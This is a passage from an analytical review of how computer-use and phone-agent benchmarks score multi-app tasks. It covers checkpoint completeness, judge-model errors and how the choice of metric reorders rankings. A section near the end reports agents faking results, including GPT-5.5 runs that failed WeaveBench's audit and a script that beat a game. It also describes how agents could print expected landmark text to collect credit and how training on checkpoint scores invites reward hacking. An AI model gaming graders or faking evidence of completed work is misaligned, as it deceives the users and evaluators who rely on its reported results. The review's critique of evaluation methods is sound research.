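Li and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the number of applications from that of task length. They compared single-app (L1) and multi-app (L2) tasks that needed about the same minimum number of steps, 10.92 and 11.26 on average. The checkpoint score was 65.74% on the single-app tasks and 35.14% on the multi-app tasks, and the pass rates were 46.15% and 14.29%, respectively. They conclude that the main bottlenecks are switching applications and keeping track of their states, rather than the number of steps.

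This is the most direct evidence that working across applications itself makes tasks harder. The step limits strengthen it somewhat. L2 tasks allow 25 steps and L1 tasks only 15, so the agent had more room for mistakes on the multi-app tasks and still did worse.

But the task sets were probably small. Li and colleagues don't give the sets' sizes or name the model. If one model attempted each task once, a pass rate of 46.15% means 6 of 13 tasks or 12 of 26. The multi-app rate of 14.29% fits any number of tasks that is a multiple of seven, so the result could come from something like 6 passes out of 13 against 2 out of 14.

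Tasks with the same number of steps can also involve different kinds of work. Thunderbird appears in 72 of WindowsWorld's tasks, often as the last application in a sequence. In Fan and colleagues' tests on OSWorld-MCP, their reasoning model completed only 10.7% of Thunderbird-only tasks, even with tools available for other apps. A multi-app task that ends with an email may therefore be hard because of the email program.

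The labels aren't entirely reliable either. One published example of an L1 task is to look something up in Chrome and copy a paragraph into Notepad, even though that takes two applications. Mislabeling like this would tend to make the measured gap smaller.

The separate effect of working across applications is still poorly measured. A better test would give agents the same task twice, once with all the information in one application and once with it split between two.

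### With tools, and without a screen

API calls should help with multi-app tasks if they let an agent skip some of the screen work in each app. Fan and colleagues found that tools raised the reasoning model's accuracy on OSWorld-MCP's multi-app tasks from 8.3% to 14.9%. Tools also raised the non-reasoning model's accuracy on these tasks from 7.0% to 9.9%, but lowered its overall accuracy.

Tool calls may not explain all of the gains. The reasoning model called a tool on only 11% of the multi-app tasks, and the other model on 4%. To account for the gains, tool calls would have to have turned well over half of the tasks where they were used from failures into passes. The longer prompt or chance probably contributed, as in the apps where neither model called a tool.

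In the same results, difficulty also varied widely by app. With tools available, the reasoning model completed 68.6% of the VS Code tasks but only 18.3% of the spreadsheet tasks, not much more than the 14.9% it completed of the multi-app tasks.

In WeaveBench's comparison of GPT-5.5 with and without a screen on OSWorld, described earlier, multi-app tasks surprisingly weren't harder than average for either agent. The command-line agent passed about 79% of both the multi-app tasks and the whole set, and the screen agent's pass rate was about six points higher on the multi-app tasks than overall. These results are no evidence that using a screen is the main source of difficulty in multi-app tasks.

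The scores suggest that a strong model can move between apps on fairly short tasks without a noticeable drop in performance, although OSWorld's multi-app tasks may happen to be easy for GPT-5.5. The large gaps in the phone benchmarks come from much weaker models.

It is harder to tell whether this holds for long workflows. The tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* involve 2.44 apps or services on average, compared with 1.35 in the original OSWorld, but they also take a person about 48 times as long. Either change could explain the much lower completion rates. Tasks in a single app can also be very demanding. In the bracket task described earlier, the agent made geometry errors unrelated to moving between apps.

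## When do checkpoint scores mislead?

A checkpoint score can be too low because the agent completed the task in a way the designers hadn't anticipated, or too high because a failed run left the expected traces. The checkpoints can also omit important steps, and the program, model or person applying them can make mistakes.

### Correct runs that miss the listed steps

In MCPWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's key-step score was more than five points below its pass rate when it had both the screen and MCP tools. With the screen alone, the gap was smaller, with a key-step score of 68.82% and a pass rate of 70.65%. Partial credit from failed runs can only raise the key-step score relative to the pass rate, so these gaps suggest that some runs succeeded without steps that the annotators considered essential.

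Averaging could also produce this gap. Yan and colleagues marked key steps for most tasks but not all, and they don't explain how the others enter the average. Suppose 20 of the 201 tasks had no key steps, the agent passed all 20, and the average left them out. The pass rate on the other 181 tasks would be about 67%, which is below the key-step score. In the hybrid setting, it would take at least 37 such tasks to explain the gap. Yan and colleagues did see agents with shell access reach the goal while skipping key steps, but the gap is a poor measure of how often this happens.

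The problem is much worse when a benchmark accepts only one recorded sequence of actions. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) collected 508 phone tasks from existing datasets and found an average of 2.95 acceptable actions at each step. To book a flight, for example, a user might press the search button, type a destination or choose a suggested trip.

One remedy is to keep one recorded run as the default and list the acceptable alternatives at each step. Language models proposed the alternatives, annotators corrected the lists, and three people voted on each step. An agent gets credit for any action on the list. Whichever action the agent chose, the program then shows it the next screen of the default run and updates its history as if it had taken the default action.

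To test this, Im and colleagues ran the phone agent M3A with GPT-4.1 on tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that checks the state of apps on a simulated phone. They compared four ways of grading:

| Grading method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| One recorded path | 16.18% |
| MobiBench, with several accepted actions per step | 33.97% |
| AndroidWorld's own checks | 30.63% |
| People reviewing the full runs | 32.27% |

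Accepting only one path halved the agent's apparent success and hid much of the difference between models. In their best setups, GPT-4.1 scored 42.72% on MobiBench and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 32.68%, a gap of ten points, but they were only about four points apart when graded against a single path.

Im and colleagues report that MobiBench agrees with human evaluators 94.72% of the time, but this number seems to compare only overall pass rates. MobiBench's pass rate of 33.97% is about 5.3% higher than the human evaluators' 32.27%, and subtracting 5.3 from 100 gives 94.7. The same calculation reproduces the paper's agreement figures for the other two methods. Two graders can report similar pass rates and still disagree about which tasks the agent passed.

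On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, MobiBench gave a pass rate of 47.91%, while people gave 17.36%. Im and colleagues explain that the default run is often the shortest route. If an agent chooses an acceptable but longer route, MobiBench puts it back on the short one, so the agent never has to handle the extra steps. For the same reason, MobiBench can't test whether an agent recovers after opening the wrong screen.

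### Letting the agent follow its own path

*Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Mobile-Bench, lets the agent's choices determine which page it sees next. The agent moves through a map of app pages that a program recorded in advance by exploring the apps at random. Checkpoints come from details in the request. If a user wants a MacBook with a certain memory size, model and colour, the agent has to select each detail on some page. It earns credit for these selections whichever path it takes, and it passes if it reaches the final page.

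When Xu and colleagues accepted more paths, the pass rate on simple tasks rose in seven of eleven comparisons in their table, fell in three and stayed at zero in one. Accepting more paths should raise pass rates, and they write that performance was consistently higher under this method. The pass rate of Qwen-VL-Max in the agent program AppAgent fell from 20.5% to 12.6%, even though its step score rose from 58.6% to 67.6%.

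The two tests differ in more than the number of paths they accept. The single-path test supplies the correct page and history at every step, so one mistake can't lead to another, as it can in the multi-path test. GPT-4o gained the most, from 13.5% to 25.6%, in a program that checks whether each action had the expected effect. The multi-path test is more realistic, but the change in score doesn't by itself show how much the single-path test had been undercounting.

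*MobiFlow* (2026), led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, builds its maps from successful runs. People record several ways of doing a task, and a program merges equivalent screens so that an action recorded on one works on all of them. Seven recordings were enough to cover every valid path the team identified for posting a comment on the social network Weibo, a task of about 15 steps.

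The benchmark measures progress by how close the agent gets to the goal on this map. If the start is ten steps from the goal and the agent gets within four steps of it, its completion rate should be 60%. The printed formula is reversed and would give full marks to an agent that never left the first screen, but the accompanying description is clear. No particular step is compulsory, so an agent can take any valid route without losing marks. *MobiFlow* claims closer agreement with human judgement than AndroidWorld, but gives no figure.

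A model's score can vary widely between benchmarks. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model specialised for screen work, passed 7.68% of the tasks on MobiBench, while what appears to be the same model passed 60.4% on MobiFlow. The tasks differ, but much of the gap may come from two steps: opening the app and declaring the task finished. When Im and colleagues ignored these steps, the model's pass rate on MobiBench rose to 32.09%. They suspect that small models handle them badly because each occurs only once per task in the training data. A score can therefore depend more on whether the benchmark requires these steps than on how many paths it accepts.

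None of the three benchmarks solves the problem for hybrid agents. The benchmarks record screen actions, so a deep link that skips several screens may not match anything on the map. *MobiFlow* leaves support for MCP to future work.

### Checking states instead of actions

For agents that can use API calls, it is better to check the resulting state, as CRAB and OSWorld 2.0 do. These checks can take a lot of work to write and maintain. AndroidWorld's took 17,458 lines of code for 116 tasks, according to Im and colleagues, and an app update can break them.

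The state a checkpoint requires can also be too specific. In WindowsWorld's task of cropping a logo and emailing it, the request that Li and colleagues published doesn't name the new file, yet two of the four checkpoints require a file called `logo_cropped.png`. An agent that chose another name could do everything the user asked and still lose half the credit under a strict judge.

The instructions for generating these tasks forbid checkpoints from including a value that is missing from the request. This example breaks that rule but got through automated checks and human review, so there may be others. A simple way to catch them is to have someone complete the task from the request alone, then grade that person's work against the checkpoints.

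### Failed runs that score well

An agent can also satisfy every checkpoint and still get the wrong answer. *SUPER* (2024), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, warns of this. Its agents must run experiments from little-known research code and report the results. For partial credit, a program searches the output for two to six "landmarks" per task, such as a line announcing that training is complete. That line will appear even if the agent trained the model with the wrong settings.

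On 152 of the shorter problems in *SUPER*, the best agent reached 74.9% of the landmarks but got only 46.1% of the answers right. Some of this gap is real partial progress, which landmarks are meant to measure. But another comparison suggests that landmarks are better at detecting whether the code ran than whether it produced the right result. A cruder test in *SUPER* checks only that the requested script ran for a minimum time without an error. This test agreed with the landmark score in 90% of cases (counting more than half the landmarks as a success), but with the correctness of the answer in only 69%.

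Checkpoint scores can also be too low. On the full-length tasks, an agent using the model Mixtral 8x22B scored 1.1% for correct answers and 0.0% for landmarks. With 45 tasks, 1.1% is about half of one task's answers, so it could easily be a lucky guess. *SUPER* notes that an agent might also miss landmarks by taking an approach the designers didn't expect.

Text matching in Mobile-Bench has a similar weakness, as the example of the swapped departure and arrival cities showed.

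Many checkpoint formulas also add credit but never subtract it. If the checkpoint is that the right friend received the flight details, an agent that then sends them to three other people still gets full marks. On MobiFlow, a wrong tap may leave the screen unchanged or lead to a blank page, so an agent that would have deleted something on a real phone does no damage in the test.

Designers can catch harms they anticipate by adding checkpoints for things that must stay the same, such as the protected row in OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task. To catch other harms, a grader has to compare the whole state before and after the run and decide which changes were allowed. This is practical in a simulated environment but difficult with real apps, where messages, advertisements and recommendations change on their own.

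An agent can pass tasks designed to be impossible by giving up. UiPath's screen agent passed half of WindowsWorld's impossible tasks, the best result on that group, but only 3% of the single-app tasks and none of the feasible multi-app ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent often judging tasks to be incomplete. Based on the percentages, six of its seven passes came from impossible tasks. A score for recognising impossible tasks means little unless it is reported with the number of feasible tasks the agent wrongly rejected.

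### When the list is incomplete

The 80% overlap between generated and human checkpoints on Mobile-Bench's multi-app tasks comes from a comparison that Deng and colleagues made for 100 tasks in each of the three groups. Across all 300, they report an overlap of 0.86, again as a share of the benchmark's own checkpoints. Dividing by the human checkpoints instead shows how much of the human lists the benchmark covers:

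| | One app, one task | One app, several tasks | Several apps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's checkpoints | 395 | 546 | 513 | 1,454 |
| Human checkpoints | 412 | 598 | 623 | 1,633 |
| In both lists | 372 | 466 | 412 | 1,250 |
| Shared ÷ benchmark's | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Shared ÷ human | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The ratio is 0.77 for the whole sample (1,250 ÷ 1,633) and 0.66 for multi-app tasks (412 ÷ 623). The benchmark is therefore least complete on multi-app tasks, where checkpoints should be most useful for studying planning.

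Across 100 multi-app tasks, the benchmark's lists omit 211 checkpoints that people chose and include 101 that they didn't, or about two missing and one extra per task. An agent can therefore skip a step that people chose as a checkpoint without losing credit, and may lose credit for skipping an unnecessary one. An agent that satisfied every human checkpoint and nothing else would score only 80% on the benchmark's list.

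The human lists are also an imperfect standard, because two people might divide the same task differently. Deng and colleagues don't report how well the human lists agree, so some of the apparent omissions could be differences in wording or detail. Still, coverage falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.66 as the tasks get more complicated, which is hard to explain by wording alone.

Xu and colleagues found a similar decline when they generated task instructions automatically for Mobile-Bench-v2. Reviewers rated 96% of the generated instructions for simple tasks at least as good as human-checked ones, but only 82.5% for complex tasks. The team then revised the weaker instructions by hand in the 800-task subset used for testing.

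In pilot studies for MobiBench, annotators had trouble listing every valid action from scratch, but were good at removing wrong actions and adding missing ones when given a draft list. The same approach should work for checkpoints, provided that reviewers look for omissions as well as errors. Running several different agents also helps, because one may find a valid solution that nobody on the team thought of.

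### When the judge is wrong

A judge model can identify the same result in different forms, but it also introduces errors. WindowsWorld reports a kappa of 0.87 between its judge and human graders on 518 checkpoints.

That is strong agreement, but the judge could still make a fair number of mistakes. If the agents had satisfied about half of the checkpoints, a kappa of 0.87 would mean that the judge and the people disagreed on about 7% of them, or 35 of the 518. If each task had five checkpoints and the errors were independent, nearly 30% of tasks would have at least one wrong decision. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out when averaged over many tasks, so the benchmark's overall score is more reliable than its checkpoint results for any single run.

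Li and colleagues trace most of the disagreements to what the judge could see. It sometimes gave credit for an action that looked successful in the history when another window was hiding the result. It also missed states that the agent had reached briefly before minimising or switching windows. Both mistakes seem more likely in multi-app tasks, where agents often switch windows, but the reported kappa doesn't separate these from single-app tasks.

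The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, was also one of the models being tested. With screenshots and the accessibility tree, it satisfied 14.79% of the checkpoints on the hardest feasible tasks and passed 10% of those tasks. Gemini 3 Pro satisfied twice as many checkpoints (29.68%) but passed only 6.52% of the tasks. The difference in pass rates could easily be chance, since it comes from about five passes against three. But the overall kappa doesn't rule out that the judge was more lenient with its own runs. Using a judge that isn't in the comparison would avoid this problem.

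OSWorld 2.0 scores most checkpoints with ordinary code, which limits the effect of a judge model's errors. Code applies rules consistently, but it can still misgrade a run if a rule is wrong. The benchmark's designers audited the graders before using them, but their later review found a possible fault in the grader or the environment in at least 30% of each model's runs.

Human graders also disagree, even with the full record of each run. Three people graded the AndroidWorld runs for MobiBench, and their agreement was 93.01%. No automatic grader can be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree with one another.

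A judge model would be easier to check if it had to quote the log entry or identify the screenshot behind each decision. A reviewer could then look at that evidence without replaying the whole run. This would expose decisions with no basis in the record, but not mistakes like WindowsWorld's false positives, where the history contained an action that looked successful.

### Faked results

An agent can also produce something that looks like the required result without doing the work. WeaveBench's judge therefore audits the whole run, including the commands the agent used to produce its evidence. This audit cut GPT-5.5's passes on 114 tasks from 61 (53.5%) to 38 (33.3%), so more than a third of the runs that had seemed successful no longer counted. Some of these may not have been faked, because the audit can also find that an agent skipped required work without trying to hide it.

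The audit also relies on a judge model, which could accept a convincing fake or mistake an unusual but legitimate method for cheating. The second risk is greater for hybrid agents, since they often use the command line to reach a result that a person would reach on the screen. Stating in the task which methods are allowed helps. GPT-5.5's script for the dinosaur game defeated the purpose of that test, but a user who only wanted a high score might not have minded.

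Checkpoints that look for text are especially easy to fake. *SUPER* searches the output of everything the agent runs, so an agent could get credit for a landmark by printing the expected phrase itself. It has little reason to do this if it doesn't know the landmarks. The risk grows when developers use checkpoint scores as a reward in training, because the model can then learn to do whatever raises the score. Fan and colleagues' bonus for tool calls produced a milder version of this effect.

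### How the choice of score changes the ranking

The ranking of two agents can reverse when a benchmark scores progress instead of final success. On *SUPER*'s full-length tasks, with GPT-4o as the model, the agent program SWE-Agent had more correct answers than ReAct-SUPER (16.3% against 14.4%), but ReAct-SUPER reached more of the landmarks used to measure progress (42.6% against 36.8%). The difference in correct answers is within the variation between repeated runs, so the landmark score separates the two agents more clearly, even though progress matters less than final success.

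*MobiFlow* reports a similar reversal. UI-TARS-1.5 passed more tasks than GUI-Owl (60.4% against 55.7%), but GUI-Owl had the higher completion rate (77.9% against 76.3%). If passed tasks count as 100% complete, GUI-Owl completed an average of about 50% of each task it failed, and UI-TARS-1.5 about 40%. A user who wants finished work would choose UI-TARS-1.5, while one who plans to take over when the agent gets stuck might prefer GUI-Owl.

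These examples compare different measures, but changing the weights within a single measure can have the same effect. Take a Mobile-Bench task with one app checkpoint, four key phrases and one API command, and two invented runs:

| | Run A, mostly API calls | Run B, screen only |
|---|---|---|
| App checkpoint | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Key phrases | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| API command | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
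| Score if every checkpoint counts equally | 67% | 83% |
| Score if each type counts equally | 83% | 67% |

Run B scores higher if every checkpoint has the same weight, and run A scores higher by the same margin if every type of checkpoint has the same weight. Without Mobile-Bench's actual weights, a reader can't tell how much the published scores favour agents that use the expected API calls.
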